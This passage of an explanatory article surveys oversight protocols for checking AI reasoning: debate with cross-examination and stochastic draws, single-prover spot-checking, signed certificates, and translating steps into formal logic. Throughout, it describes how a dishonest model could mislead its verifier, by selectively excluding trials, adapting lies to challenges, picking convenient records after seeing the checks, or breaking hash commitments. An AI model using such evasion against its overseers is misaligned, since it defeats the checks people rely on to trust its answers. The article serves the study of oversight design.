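3. V reads only those entries and checks whether the disputed one follows from them, asking people at most one question. If it follows, A wins. Otherwise B wins.

In the five steps about a caffeine trial, the solver misread four weeks as six. B should name step 3, which gives the trial's length, and a person can then compare the dates. If B named step 4, which says that the trial meets every criterion, B would lose, because that step follows from step 3 and V doesn't check whether the earlier entries are true.

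The honest debater always wins, and Theorem 5.3 bounds the time and oracle questions needed. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task and *l* the length of the longest question to the oracle. The honest debater needs O(*T* log *T*) time, and the verifier needs O(*l* log *T*) time and O(1) oracle questions, where O(…) means "at most a fixed multiple of". The log *T* factor appears because writing down a position in a transcript of *T* entries takes about log₂ *T* bits. If the transcript grows from 10,000 entries to a million, this factor rises by only half.

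The proof has two cases. If A is honest, every entry is correct and passes the check wherever B points. If A's answer is wrong, B can carry out the task independently and compare the two transcripts. They end with different answers, so they must differ somewhere. All the entries before the first difference are correct, so A's entry at that point can't follow from them, and V rejects it.

V checks B's objection and rejects it if it is false, so no opponent can defeat a correct solver. But the reader is protected from a wrong solver only if B finds a real error. In the previous section, a critic could do damage by missing errors or by inventing them. Debate removes the danger of invented errors in this setting, where V's checks are always right.

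### Cross-examination

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a halving version that doesn't use a full written transcript. V has to read the computation's complete state at each midpoint, which takes O(*S* log *T*) time if the task uses *S* symbols of memory (Theorem 5.1). In the caffeine review, that state would include every study kept so far and everything the model had recorded about each one. V would read about 14 such states for a task of 10,000 steps.

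Cross-examination removes this burden. Barnes and Christiano introduced it in 2020, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it as the right to question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. This separation is easy to arrange with language models, either by running a second copy or by deleting the earlier messages from the model's context. V may also read only selected parts of the record.

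Questioning copies of a debater makes it harder to adapt a lie to the challenge. A debater who hears the challenge first can choose a story that fits it, but a copy that hasn't heard it must give an answer that fits every possible challenge. A debater can still tell one false story consistently, but that story contains an error that B can point to. Writing out the whole transcript before B chooses which part to challenge has the same effect.

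In a small experiment from 2018, the honest player in a debate won more often when the liar had to commit to an answer in advance. Irving and colleagues had two players reveal six pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the players chose the pixels, the honest one won 74.4% of games if the liar could change the false answer during play, and 88.9% if the liar had to name it beforehand.

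### When people disagree

Many questions of judgement have no fixed answer. Readers will disagree, for example, about whether a trial has a clear methodological flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat each human answer as the answer of a person picked at random. If 75% of people would see a flaw, the answer is "flawed" with probability 0.75.

When readers' judgments vary by chance, a dishonest debater has another way to cheat, which Irving and colleagues described in 2018 but did not solve. Suppose readers split evenly on whether to include each of 40 of the caffeine trials. A could keep every trial that favours caffeine and drop every one that doesn't. Half of all readers would agree with each decision, so B could not call any single one wrong. Yet the probability that 40 random readers, each judging one trial, would make exactly those decisions is about one in a trillion.

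The stochastic protocol prevents this by taking the choice away from both debaters. At each step:

1. A states a probability *p̂* that the answer is yes.
2. Each side obtains a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of its opponent, so that neither number can depend on the other.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is at most *p̂*, A records a yes, and otherwise a no.
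4. B either lets the debate continue or stops it.

If B stops the debate, V asks *r* people the question and compares the share who answer yes with *p̂*. A loses if the two differ by 1/(4*d*) or more, where *d* sets the precision of the test. Otherwise, B loses. If B never stops the debate, the last entry in the transcript determines the outcome.

Adding the numbers makes the draw fair. If they are 0.83 and 0.42, the sum is 1.25 and the result is 0.25. The result is truly random as long as one of the numbers is, whatever the other number is. An honest debater can therefore guarantee a fair draw without trusting the opponent.

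### When small errors change the answer

V can detect a false probability only if it is far enough from the true one. A could misstate thousands of probabilities by amounts too small to detect and so change the final answer. The protocol therefore works only for tasks in which such small changes have a limited combined effect.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this as a Lipschitz condition. Let *O* be the true oracle, *O*′ any other oracle, and *δ* the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one question. A task is *K*-Lipschitz if replacing *O* with *O*′ changes the probability of a final yes by less than *K* × *δ*, so a task with a small *K* is robust.

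They compare two statistics about a population. Suppose 1,000 people answer a question, and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being recorded wrongly. The expected share of yeses changes by at most 0.1 percentage points, so its *K* is about 1. The XOR of the answers, which is 1 if the number of yeses is odd and 0 if it is even, would be wrong about 43% of the time, and its *K* is about 1,000. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more familiar case, in which one bad paper overturns a claim that rests on a majority of 50 out of 99 papers.

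Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that it is hardly meaningful to ask for an answer this fragile. That seems right for XOR, but less so for their motivating example, a contract in which every passage matters. If 99% of readers would approve each of 10,000 passages, and one reader judges each passage, at least one reader will almost certainly object. One remedy is redundancy, which Chen and colleagues suggest for their single-prover method. If 25 readers judge each passage and the majority decides, all 10,000 passages will almost certainly pass. Redundancy fails for passages on which readers are nearly evenly split.

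By Theorem 6.2, the protocol reaches the completeness of 3/5 and soundness of 2/5 mentioned earlier for a *K*-Lipschitz task. The honest debater runs in O(*K*²*T* log *T*) time, the verifier runs in O(*K*² + *l* log *T*) time, and people answer O(*K*²) questions.

The protocol sets *d* to 150*K*, rounded up. An honest A can estimate each probability to within 1/(8*d*) by simulating many human answers, so if B objects, V rules for A about 98% of the time. If a dishonest A misstates a probability by 3/(4*d*) or more, an honest B will almost certainly stop the debate and win. A can make smaller misstatements without losing, but the Lipschitz condition limits their combined effect on the final answer to *K*/*d*, which is at most 1/150.

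### One disputed trial

Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the protocol to part 2 of the caffeine plan, where the model must exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. A examines a trial and estimates a probability of 0.75 that a person would call it flawed. If the random draw is 0.25, which is below 0.75, A records a flaw and excludes the trial.

If B expects only 40% of people to see a flaw, B should stop the debate. V then puts the question to human raters. If 41% of them see a flaw, A loses. If 75% do, B loses the whole debate, even if A made a real mistake elsewhere. B should therefore save its one objection for a step where it is confident.

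Suppose instead that the draw had been 0.90. A would have kept the trial, although most people consider it flawed. B would have had no grounds to object, because a quarter of people would have kept it too. The protocol tests the stated probability but leaves the recorded answer to chance. This is one reason a single debate can give the wrong result and repeating it helps.

The protocol could also expose the biased selection described at the start, where a model cites real flaws in unfavourable trials but not similar flaws in favourable ones. A must state a probability for every trial, including those it keeps. If A states a 10% probability that a person would object to a favourable trial, and 70% of people actually would, B can win on that trial alone. A reader who checked only the stated reasons for exclusion would not examine that trial.

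### What "constant" means in practice

The number of people V must ask doesn't depend on the length of the transcript, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it constant. They set it at *r* = 192*d*² log 100, and their proof shows that the logarithm is natural. For a very robust task with *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and *r* is about 19.9 million people. For *K* = 10, *r* is about 2 billion.

Most of this comes from the precision required. With *d* = 150, V has to detect a discrepancy of 1/600, so if A claims 75%, V must distinguish that from about 75.2%. Few questions about clinical trials have 20 million people qualified to answer them.

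The alternative is to have real people carry out the plan, with one person answering each time it calls for a judgement. A task with 10,000 judgements would need 10,000 answers this way, while the debate would need about 2,000 times as many. With these constants, debate saves human effort only on tasks with more than about 20 million judgements.

But the figure is an unoptimised constant from a proof and is easy to reduce. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, shows that about 3.3 million answers are enough for the same reliability. Also setting *d* to 20 lowers the number to about 59,000, which is still a lot for one disputed step. The proof works with this setting too, but the verifier accepts true claims at least 59% of the time and false ones up to about 44% of the time, so the debate must be repeated more times to reach the same confidence.

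Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of Theorem 6.2 in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They advise readers who are unsure to trust this version, whose constants differ from the printed ones. The figure of 20 million therefore applies only to the protocol as printed. The Lean theorem gives 3/5 for both completeness and soundness. Irving (2023) explains in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* that both are probabilities of success, so a soundness of 3/5 matches the paper's 2/5 chance of accepting a false claim.

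According to the project's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the computer-checked Lean proof covers the correctness of the protocol and counts only oracle questions as time. It also treats the random draw as a fixed part of the rules, so it doesn't cover the exchange of numbers between copies. The check makes an error in the mathematics very unlikely, but it doesn't establish that real models behave like the debaters in the theorem, and Irving described the paper as "just a baby step".

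### How many bits the judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time*, the 2026 paper that gave the figure of 23 bits for a million logical operations, uses a different measure of the judge's work, called Debate Query Complexity. This is the smallest number of bits the judge must read to decide correctly when both debaters play perfectly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this number is at most log₂(*s*) + 3, where *s* is the number of gates in a circuit that performs the computation. A gate is a single logical operation on two bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes the address of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the address, which takes log₂(*s*) bits, and then the gate's output and two inputs, which are one bit each. For a circuit with 10^12 gates, the judge reads about 43 bits, about 40 of which are the address. Each doubling of the number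 of gates adds one bit.

The same trick can shorten the judge's work in any other debate. Once the debaters have finished, Alice writes out the computation the judge would have performed on the record, and Bob disputes one gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that if a fast judge can decide a problem through debate, a judge can also decide it by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

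No judge can do much better. A judge who reads *q* bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can reach fewer than 2^*q* different positions in total. So if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, *q* must be at least about log₂ *n*. Letting the judge choose positions at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a computation that contains no human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both restrictions among their open problems. Bits are also a poor measure of human time, since an expert may need an hour to answer "Is this study clearly flawed?", and the answer is a single bit.

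### What the debaters and judges must be able to do

Doubly-efficient debate assumes that both models can predict human judgements very accurately on any question that comes up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate the models. If B wrongly predicts what people would say, it may stop an honest debate and lose, or let a false probability pass.

The theorems also take human judgement as the standard of correctness. If most raters would overlook a subtle flaw in a trial, a debater who points it out will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

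People take part only during training. Once the models are in use, the debate still runs, but users accept A's answer unless B objects, so B's silence is the only evidence that the answer is right. Irving and colleagues worried that two models that have both learned to be honest could forget how to spot lies, and then one could start lying again and win for a while. Irving and colleagues suggest training against a pool of earlier opponents, but say that this isn't guaranteed to work.

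### The transcript has to exist

The main limit is that A must write out the whole task in steps that people could check. V reads very little of this transcript, but A has to produce it and B has to search it for errors. This is also true when the model writes its own plan, which B can then dispute too.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same work, considers whether such a transcript always exists. Human judgement and the model's reasoning are both computations, and computer scientists usually assume that any reasonable computer can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. If so, there should be a version that people can check and that is only polynomially longer than the model's own. That version could still be far too long. If the length is squared, for example, 10,000 steps that only a model can judge become 100 million steps that people can judge.

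The post describes a more extreme possibility. During training, a model may learn a shortcut that answers a question almost instantly, while a justification that people could check would be about as long as the entire training data. Neither debater could write out that justification, so the theorem's guarantee of an efficient honest strategy would be useless in practice.

For this reason, Li and colleagues say that doubly-efficient debate covers a more limited class of problems than later protocols do. A could instead write the short version and expand only the step that B disputes, but this allows a dishonest debater to build an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

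## Spot-checking a single model

Debate protects the reader from a wrong answer only if the second model finds the error and objects. Chen and colleagues doubt that we can count on this. They argue that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and training that makes the models compete. They worry most about the need for a truthful model, because in some tasks lying may be no harder than refuting a lie.

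The theorems on doubly-efficient debate weaken the objection about equal ability, because they allow the dishonest model unlimited computing power as long as the honest one can carry out the task. It is harder to show that training will make the second model look for errors. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a developer would have to show, among other things, that training has come close to a global equilibrium, where neither model could do much better by playing differently, before relying on debate. If training stops well short of that, the second model may miss errors that it could have learned to find.

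Chen and colleagues therefore ask whether a single prover could be enough. The verifier would question it directly and accept only claims that pass its checks. If the prover were dishonest or incompetent, the verifier would be left with no answer, which is better than a false one.

### Why the proof has to work with an oracle

Shamir's theorem for a single prover doesn't relativize, meaning that it fails once the computation consults an oracle. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute says an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, because the verifiers are people.

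Shamir's method turns "yes" and "no" into 1 and 0, writes "*x* and *y*" as *x* × *y*, and then tests the result at other numbers, such as 7 and 12. A formula still has a value at those numbers, but a person who can judge whether a trial is flawed cannot judge a "trial" described by a string of arbitrary numbers.

### Why one prover can't prove everything

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan prove in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (2024) that no single-prover method can avoid this for every computation. "ROM" stands for the random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers are random and independent of one another.

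The proof uses computations like the earlier example with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, where the result depends on whether the number of yeses is odd. Suppose the number is even and the prover is trying to convince the verifier that it is odd. The prover picks one question at random, pretends that the oracle gave the opposite answer, and then does exactly what an honest prover would do if that answer were real.

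A verifier that asks the oracle only a few questions will probably miss the false answer. The answers it gets are then the same as if the claim were true, so it has to accept, or it would also reject honest provers. To reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to one half, it would have to ask at least 500 of the 1,000 questions.

A longer conversation doesn't help, because the prover can keep up the pretence in every reply. Assuming that the prover has limited computing power doesn't help either, because the pretence takes little more work than an honest proof.

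The theorem doesn't cover every case. Human judgement isn't random, and someone who knows how readers judged 900 trials can often predict how they will judge the next one. Some computations also don't depend on every answer. Chen and colleagues give one method for computations that still work when some answers are wrong, and another for oracles whose answers follow a strict pattern.

### Computations that survive wrong answers

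Chen and colleagues describe the task as a circuit of exact logical operations that can also include yes-or-no questions to an oracle. Every step that needs judgement must be one of these questions.

The circuit is *ε*-robust if changing at most a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers never changes the result, whatever the input. Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so changing an answer can change what the circuit asks next. We then take the true answers to the new questions, change some of those, and so on. Only the answers we changed count towards *ε*. Unlike the Lipschitz condition in doubly-efficient debate, which limits the effect of small errors in many answers, *ε*-robustness limits the effect of a few answers that may be completely wrong.

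Suppose a literature review makes 10,000 judgements and is robust with *ε* = 1%. A false conclusion then requires more than 100 wrong judgements. If the verifier checks 200 judgements at random, the chance of missing all the wrong ones is at most 0.99^200, or about 13%.

Besides checking entries at random, the verifier must confirm, without reading all 10,000 answers, that they lead to the stated conclusion. It must also prevent the prover from inventing entries after the ones to be checked are chosen.

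### Proofs of proximity

An interactive proof of proximity lets a verifier test a long record by reading only a few of its entries. The verifier must reject a record if more than a fraction *ε* of the entries would have to change to make it acceptable, but it may accept a bad record that needs fewer changes.

This weaker guarantee is enough for a robust computation, because any record that supports a false conclusion is more than *ε* away from the true record.

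When no question depends on an earlier answer, the protocol has three steps:

1. The prover puts all the questions to the oracle and records the answers. The prover and verifier then run a proof of proximity for the claim that this record leads to the stated conclusion. It ends with a list of entries that the verifier needs to read and a test that those entries must pass.
2. The prover sends those entries. The verifier puts each question to the oracle, compares the answers and applies the test.
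3. The prover shows, with an ordinary interactive proof, that these are the questions the circuit really asks at those positions.

Without step 3, the prover could correctly answer the wrong question, for example by describing a sound trial when the review's question is about a flawed one. Step 3 needs no oracle because the questions here depend only on the input. If all the checks pass, the entries almost certainly match the true record. If the conclusion is false, the proof of proximity will then very probably reject that record.

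### Questions that depend on earlier answers

In the caffeine review, the model's first questions might be about which trials are sound, and its later questions only about the trials that people judged sound. Because the later questions depend on people's earlier answers, an ordinary interactive proof can no longer show that they are the right ones.

Chen and colleagues sort the questions into *d* levels, so that each question depends only on answers from lower levels, and work backwards from the conclusion. One proof of proximity shows that the whole record leads to the conclusion. Another shows that the top-level questions the verifier read follow from the answers below them, and further proofs do the same for each lower level. The lowest questions depend only on the input, so an ordinary interactive proof can check them.

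This leaves a loophole, because a proof of proximity shows only that *some* record close to the true one leads to the questions the prover sent, and there may be many such records. A few wrong answers don't change the final conclusion, but even one can change the list of follow-up questions by adding a trial to it. The prover could therefore wait to see what the verifier asks to read, then choose whichever nearby record suits it.

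To close the loophole, the prover has to send a checksum of each level's record at the start. A checksum is a summary computed from the data, like the last digit of a bank card number. These checksums come from error-correcting codes and guarantee that at most one record close to the true one can match a given checksum. Every later proof must also show that its record matches the checksum.

The checksums are long. For 10,000 questions and *ε* = 1%, Chen and colleagues suggest making each level's checksum about half as long as the entire record. A program processes the checksums, so they take no human time, but they limit how much computation the verifier saves.

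### Using cryptography instead

A simpler protocol replaces the checksums with a cryptographic fingerprint called a hash tree. The prover computes one short string from the whole record and sends it. The prover can later reveal any single entry with a short proof that the entry belongs to that record. Finding two records with the same fingerprint would take an infeasible amount of computing, so the prover can't change its answers after sending the string.

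The prover then shows, using a method Joe Kilian published in 1992, that it knows a record that has this fingerprint and leads to the stated conclusion. Finally, the verifier picks 2/*ε* entries at random, has the prover reveal them and asks the oracle those questions. The number of entries it checks no longer depends on the number of levels.

The version with checksums is statistically sound, so even a prover with unlimited computing power will almost always fail to prove a false claim. The version with fingerprints has a weaker property, computational soundness. It stops only provers that run in polynomial time, and only if the hash function is as hard to break as cryptographers believe. This may be enough, since real models have limited computing power. But a model that learned to break the hash function could prove false claims without the verifier detecting it.

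### What the bounds mean at 1%

The table lists the bounds that Chen and colleagues prove. Here *ℓ* is the number of oracle questions in the task, *n* is the length of the input, and *D* is the circuit's depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. In the statistically sound protocols, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 2^−*σ*.

| Computation | Sound against | Oracle questions | Verifier's time |
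|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, independent questions | Any prover | O(*σ*/*ε*) | Õ(*σ*(*εℓD* + 1/*ε* + *n*)) |
| Robust, *d* levels of questions | Any prover | Õ(*σd*/*ε*) | Õ(*σd*(*εℓD* + 1/*ε* + *n*)) |
| Robust, any number of levels | Polynomial-time provers | O(1/*ε*) | Õ(1/*ε* + *n*) |
| Any, with a low-degree oracle | Polynomial-time provers | 1 | Õ(*n*) |

The Õ omits factors that are powers of the logarithm of the circuit's size. In the time bounds, it also omits the length of the questions and, for the cryptographic protocols, a factor that grows with the security level.

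The cryptographic protocol checks 200 answers when *ε* = 1%. At one minute each, that takes under three and a half hours, compared with 167 hours for all 10,000. It would still check 200 if the task had a million questions. Chen and colleagues state the chance of accepting a false claim as at most one half, though their proof gives about 14%. About 1,375 checks would reduce that chance to one in a million.

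Statistical soundness requires many more questions. For a one-in-a-million error (*σ* = 20), the protocol for independent questions needs about 2,200 of them, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. With three levels of questions, the number rises to about 12,400 times that constant, so spot-checking a task with 10,000 questions would save nothing. The verifier's computing time is also less impressive than it looks, because for a fixed *ε* the term *εℓD* grows in proportion to the number of questions.

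When every question has a fixed answer, debate needs only one human answer. Spot-checking a single model takes 200 checks because there is no opponent. It also assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer, so it doesn't directly fit questions on which readers disagree. If the majority of a panel of 25 people defined the right answer, 200 checks would take 5,000 human answers.

The protocol also requires a prover that makes no mistakes. In theory the honest prover can consult the oracle, but a real model would have to predict what people would say. The verifier rejects after a single mismatch, so a model that mispredicts one answer in 1,000 would fail about 18% of the time even if its conclusion were right. The verifier could instead check 1,000 answers and allow up to four mismatches. The same model would then pass more than 99% of the time, while a false conclusion that required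 1% of the answers to be wrong would pass about 3% of the time.

### When the oracle follows a pattern

The protocol in the last row of the table works even if one of the oracle's answers decides the whole result. But it requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial, meaning a formula built from sums and products with no very high powers.

A straight line is the simplest case. Suppose all the true answers lie on one line and the prover's answers must lie on a line too. If the prover changes even one answer, it gets a different line. The two lines share at most one point, so a check at any other point will reveal the change.

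In the protocol, the prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes the answers, and proves that the questions and answers lead to the stated conclusion. The verifier then picks a random point, asks the prover for the value of both polynomials there, and queries the oracle once. For a million questions, an oracle of degree 1,000 and 2^128 possible points, a false set of answers would pass with probability about 1 in 2^98.

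The random point usually doesn't correspond to a real question, which was the problem with Shamir's method. A computer can use a standard formula to extend any database of yes-or-no entries to such points, but a person can't extend their own judgement this way. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

### Which tasks are robust

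Like Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Chen and colleagues argue that a conclusion isn't very meaningful if a few wrong answers would overturn it. But their opening example is also a contract, where one wrong answer can change the verdict. If the contract has 10,000 passages, *ε* must be below 0.01%, and the cryptographic protocol would make more than 20,000 checks, or more than two per passage.

Chen and colleagues suggest redundancy as a remedy. It is effective against accidental errors, which are spread across the whole task, but a dishonest prover can choose where to lie. If 25 people judge each of 10,000 passages and the majority decides, the prover needs to falsify only 13 of the 250,000 answers, all about the same passage. That is about 0.005% of the answers, so the verifier would need even more checks than before (about 38,000). Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn the idea of redundancy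 into a theorem.

Votes and averages are more promising, but their robustness depends on the margin. If 700 of 1,000 answers are yes, a false verdict of "no majority" requires 200 wrong answers, and ten checks would probably catch one. If only 510 are yes, it requires just ten wrong answers, and catching one would take about 200 checks. The verifier doesn't know the margin in advance, but it could accept a majority only if the prover's record shows at least 510 yeses. A record showing a false majority would then have to contain at least ten wrong answers, but the verifier could never confirm a true majority of 505.

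If the caffeine review pools hundreds of trials of similar size, a few wrong inclusions will hardly change the average, but if one very large trial dominates the result, a single wrong answer about that trial could change the conclusion. The method also saves little work on small reviews. With *ε* = 1%, the verifier would make 200 checks on a review with 200 judgements.

Chen and colleagues haven't tested their protocols in experiments, and they leave identifying which realistic tasks are robust to future work. Their verifier also needs a description of the computation, so the method can't help when the model can do a task but no person knows how.

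### Certificates and signed answers

*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) removes the conversation between prover and verifier. The prover instead produces a short certificate and updates it after each step without going back over earlier steps, which suits an assistant that works on a task for weeks. Checking the certificate takes O(*λ*/*ε*) oracle questions, where *λ* sets the level of security. With *λ* = 128, a common choice, and *ε* = 1%, that is 12,800 times an unspecified constant.

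The method can certify an intermediate result only if that result is itself robust. For example, a wrong answer may change a review's list of included trials without changing its conclusion. The method can then certify the conclusion but not the list.

The verifier also needs a secret key, so that the prover can't tell which answers the verifier will check. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that a verifier that follows a fixed public rule can't replace one with a secret key, even for a simple majority vote, if the public setup is short and the verifier asks few questions. The prover could work out which answers the verifier would read, then choose a case where those answers are all yes but most of the others are no.

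Their other method handles tasks that aren't robust, including the contract. The oracle digitally signs every answer, and the certificate proves that each answer the model used had a valid signature. Anyone can check the certificate without asking the oracle anything.

This works well for a database or a search service, which can sign millions of answers automatically. But if the task relies on human judgement, people would have to give and sign every answer it uses, which means 10,000 answers for the contract's 10,000 passages. The method stops the model from misreporting what people said, but it doesn't save them any time.

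### Models that prove exact answers

Some tasks need no human judgement because mathematics defines the right answer exactly. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains models to answer such a task and then prove to a verifier that the answer is right. The verifier is an ordinary program, written by hand and proved sound.

Amit and colleagues trained a small language model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. Such proofs can be very short. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 91 and 65 is 13, it is enough to show that 13 divides both and that 3 × 91 − 4 × 65 = 13. The equation implies that any number that divides both 91 and 65 also divides 13, so no common divisor is larger than 13.

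The verifier is sound for every input and every possible model, meaning that it accepts a false answer with at most a small probability *s*. The guarantee about the model's ability to prove its answers holds only on average over inputs. Amit and colleagues call a model *β*-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least *β* on inputs drawn from a given distribution. Such a model answers correctly with probability at least *β* − *s* on inputs from that distribution.

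If a model can prove 90% of its answers, the user knows which ones lack a proof and can set them aside. This is more informative than a benchmark score of 90%, which doesn't identify the wrong answers.

Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such a model. In the first, the model learns to imitate records of conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. In the second, the model tries to convince the verifier, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. They describe the now common practice of training language models on automatically checkable rewards as an implementation of the second method.

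In principle, the approach covers every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, since Shamir's theorem provides an interactive proof for each. But someone has to write a verifier for the task, and nobody can write one that decides whether a clinical trial is clearly flawed.

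## Translating the steps into formal logic

A program can check a greatest common divisor reliably because arithmetic requires no interpretation. Some ordinary reasoning is similar. For example, whether a trial ran long enough for the caffeine review depends on a rule and two dates. Once someone writes the rule and dates in exact notation, a program can test whether the conclusion follows.

The fourth proposal is to do this for as many steps as possible. The program applies fixed rules to symbols, so persuasive prose has no effect on it. A critic, by contrast, is a language model, and rewording its instructions can change its verdict. The checking program can also be small enough for experts to inspect. In Lean, the language that Brown-Cohen and colleagues used to check their debate theorem, a core program called the kernel checks every proof, no matter who or what wrote it. The hard part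 is making sure each formula means the same as the sentence it came from.

### Listing the premises of each step

An earlier method made each step's premises explicit but kept them in ordinary language. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Ling, Fang and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo number the facts in a question and label each step with the facts and earlier steps it used. The same model then checked each step, given only the premises that the step cited.

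When the model judged whole solutions at once, it accepted 97% of the sound ones but caught only 7% of the flawed ones, an average accuracy of 52%. When it checked each step separately, it accepted 85% and caught 54%, which raised the average to 69%. The average was only 57% when the model's input included every premise instead of just the cited ones, so much of the gain came from removing irrelevant text.

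Filtering out solutions that failed the check reduced the share of correct final answers from 87.1% to 86.0% on one set of school maths problems. One reason is that a solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step. In one example, the model correctly calculated April's rainfall from March's, but cited only the difference between the two months, not March's figure.

The check also couldn't detect a misread word. One question asked how many pennies a girl had, meaning the coins. The model read "pennies" as a unit of money and converted her quarters into pennies too. The later steps followed from that reading, so the check found nothing wrong.

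### From a sentence to a formula

*LogicTrack* uses a logic solver, rather than a language model, to judge each step. The model doing the task writes each step in three parts: the premises, any background knowledge the step relies on (such as "a father is a parent"), and the conclusion. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, translates all three into formulas, and the solver, a conventional program called Z3, tests them.

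Z3 uses proof by refutation. It adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and looks for a way to make them all true at once. If there is none, the formulas are "unsatisfiable", and the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are.

Suppose the model argues that the caffeine review should exclude a trial that ran from 3 March to 31 March. Let *I* mean "the review includes the trial", let *w* be the trial's length in weeks, and let *a* and *b* be the days in March on which it began and ended.

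| Part of the step | In words | As a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | The review includes the trial only if it lasted at least six weeks. | *I* → *w* ≥ 6 |
| Premise 2 | The trial began on 3 March. | *a* = 3 |
| Premise 3 | The trial ended on 31 March. | *b* = 31 |
| Background knowledge | The length is the time between the two dates, and a week has seven days. | 7*w* = *b* − *a* |
| Opposite of the conclusion | The review includes the trial. | *I* |

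The last line and premise 1 give *w* ≥ 6, so 7*w* is at least 42. But the two dates are 28 days apart, so the background knowledge gives 7*w* = 28. They can't both be true, so the formulas are unsatisfiable and the step passes.

If the model leaves out the background knowledge, nothing connects the trial's length to its dates, and Z3 can satisfy the remaining formulas by setting *w* to 6. The step fails, although most readers would accept it without noticing the gap. Z3 can't prove the opposite conclusion either, so LogicTrack classifies the step as undecided.

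If the model had instead concluded that the trial lasted six weeks, Z3 would refute the step, because the complete set of formulas implies *w* = 4.

### Scoring a step and trying again

LogicTrack gives each step the score *λF* + (1 − *λ*)*V*, where *λ* weights *F* against *V*. *V* is 1 if the conclusion follows and 0 if Z3 refutes it or the translation stays malformed after repeated attempts. If the step is undecided, *V* is a fixed value *α* between 0 and 1. *F* is 1 if the premises come from the question or earlier conclusions, the background knowledge is acceptable and none of these contradict one another. Otherwise *F* is 0.

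The test for contradictions is essential because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. If the translator wrote both *w* = 6 and 7*w* = 28, every conclusion would pass.

GPT-4o-mini also checks whether the background knowledge is acceptable, but it is instructed to flag only direct conflicts with the premises. A step could therefore pass Z3's test even if its own conclusion were listed as background knowledge. Only GPT-4o-mini's check could catch this, so the method still depends partly on a language model.

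LogicTrack accepts a step if it scores at least 0.8 and the average score so far is at least 0.5. Otherwise the model receives a short account of what failed and rewrites the step. If *λ* and *α* were both 0.5, the example without its background knowledge would score 0.75, and the model could fix it by stating what it had left out. After two failed retries, LogicTrack accepts the highest-scoring attempt, so a finished solution can still contain steps that failed the check.

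### Better steps and better answers

The tests covered seven small models and eight benchmarks, ranging from artificial logic puzzles to questions about tax law. The table shows the percentage of problems each model answered correctly, and the percentage it answered correctly with every step passing the check.

| Model | Correct, alone | Correct, with LogicTrack | Correct and fully verified, alone | Correct and fully verified, with LogicTrack |
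|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0 | 81.1 | 19.4 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 | 78.5 | 21.5 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5 | 70.4 | 26.1 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.0 | 75.1 | 23.8 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3 | 70.6 | 16.3 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 | 56.8 | 9.2 | 32.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.6 | 52.8 | 18.4 | 29.8 |

LogicTrack greatly increased the number of fully verified solutions, but most models' answers improved only slightly. On LogiQA, a test of logical reading comprehension, the share of GPT-4o-mini's steps that didn't pass verification fell from 46% to 16%, but its accuracy also fell, from 62% to 55%. Gemini's share of such steps rose on three benchmarks, including an increase from 55% to 68% on tax law. LogicTrack doesn't measure how accurately GPT-4o-mini translates steps into formal logic, so it is unclear how many of the steps that didn't pass were wrong.

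The LogicTrack team also trained three of the models on about 6,000 reasoning records, many of which showed a failed step followed by its correction. Llama then answered 68.1% of problems correctly without Z3, compared with 56.8% when Z3 checked its steps as it worked. The training mostly taught Llama to reach the right answer, since about 43% of its steps still didn't pass the check, compared with 42% before training.

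Translation can also help when the solver works out the answer itself. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) compares two ways of using Gemini 2.5 Flash on 203 logic problems. The model solved 73.9% of them when it reasoned in words and 86.7% when it translated them into code for the solver Z3. Z3 rarely makes logical mistakes, so most of the 27 remaining errors probably came from the translation.

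### Translations that correct the mistake

*Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists typical translation errors. A model may drop the words "for all", invent a premise, or write "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, which a logic solver treats as two unrelated words. Many such errors make a sound step fail, which wastes time but doesn't mislead the reader. Translating a wrong step into a correct formula is more dangerous, because the step then passes.

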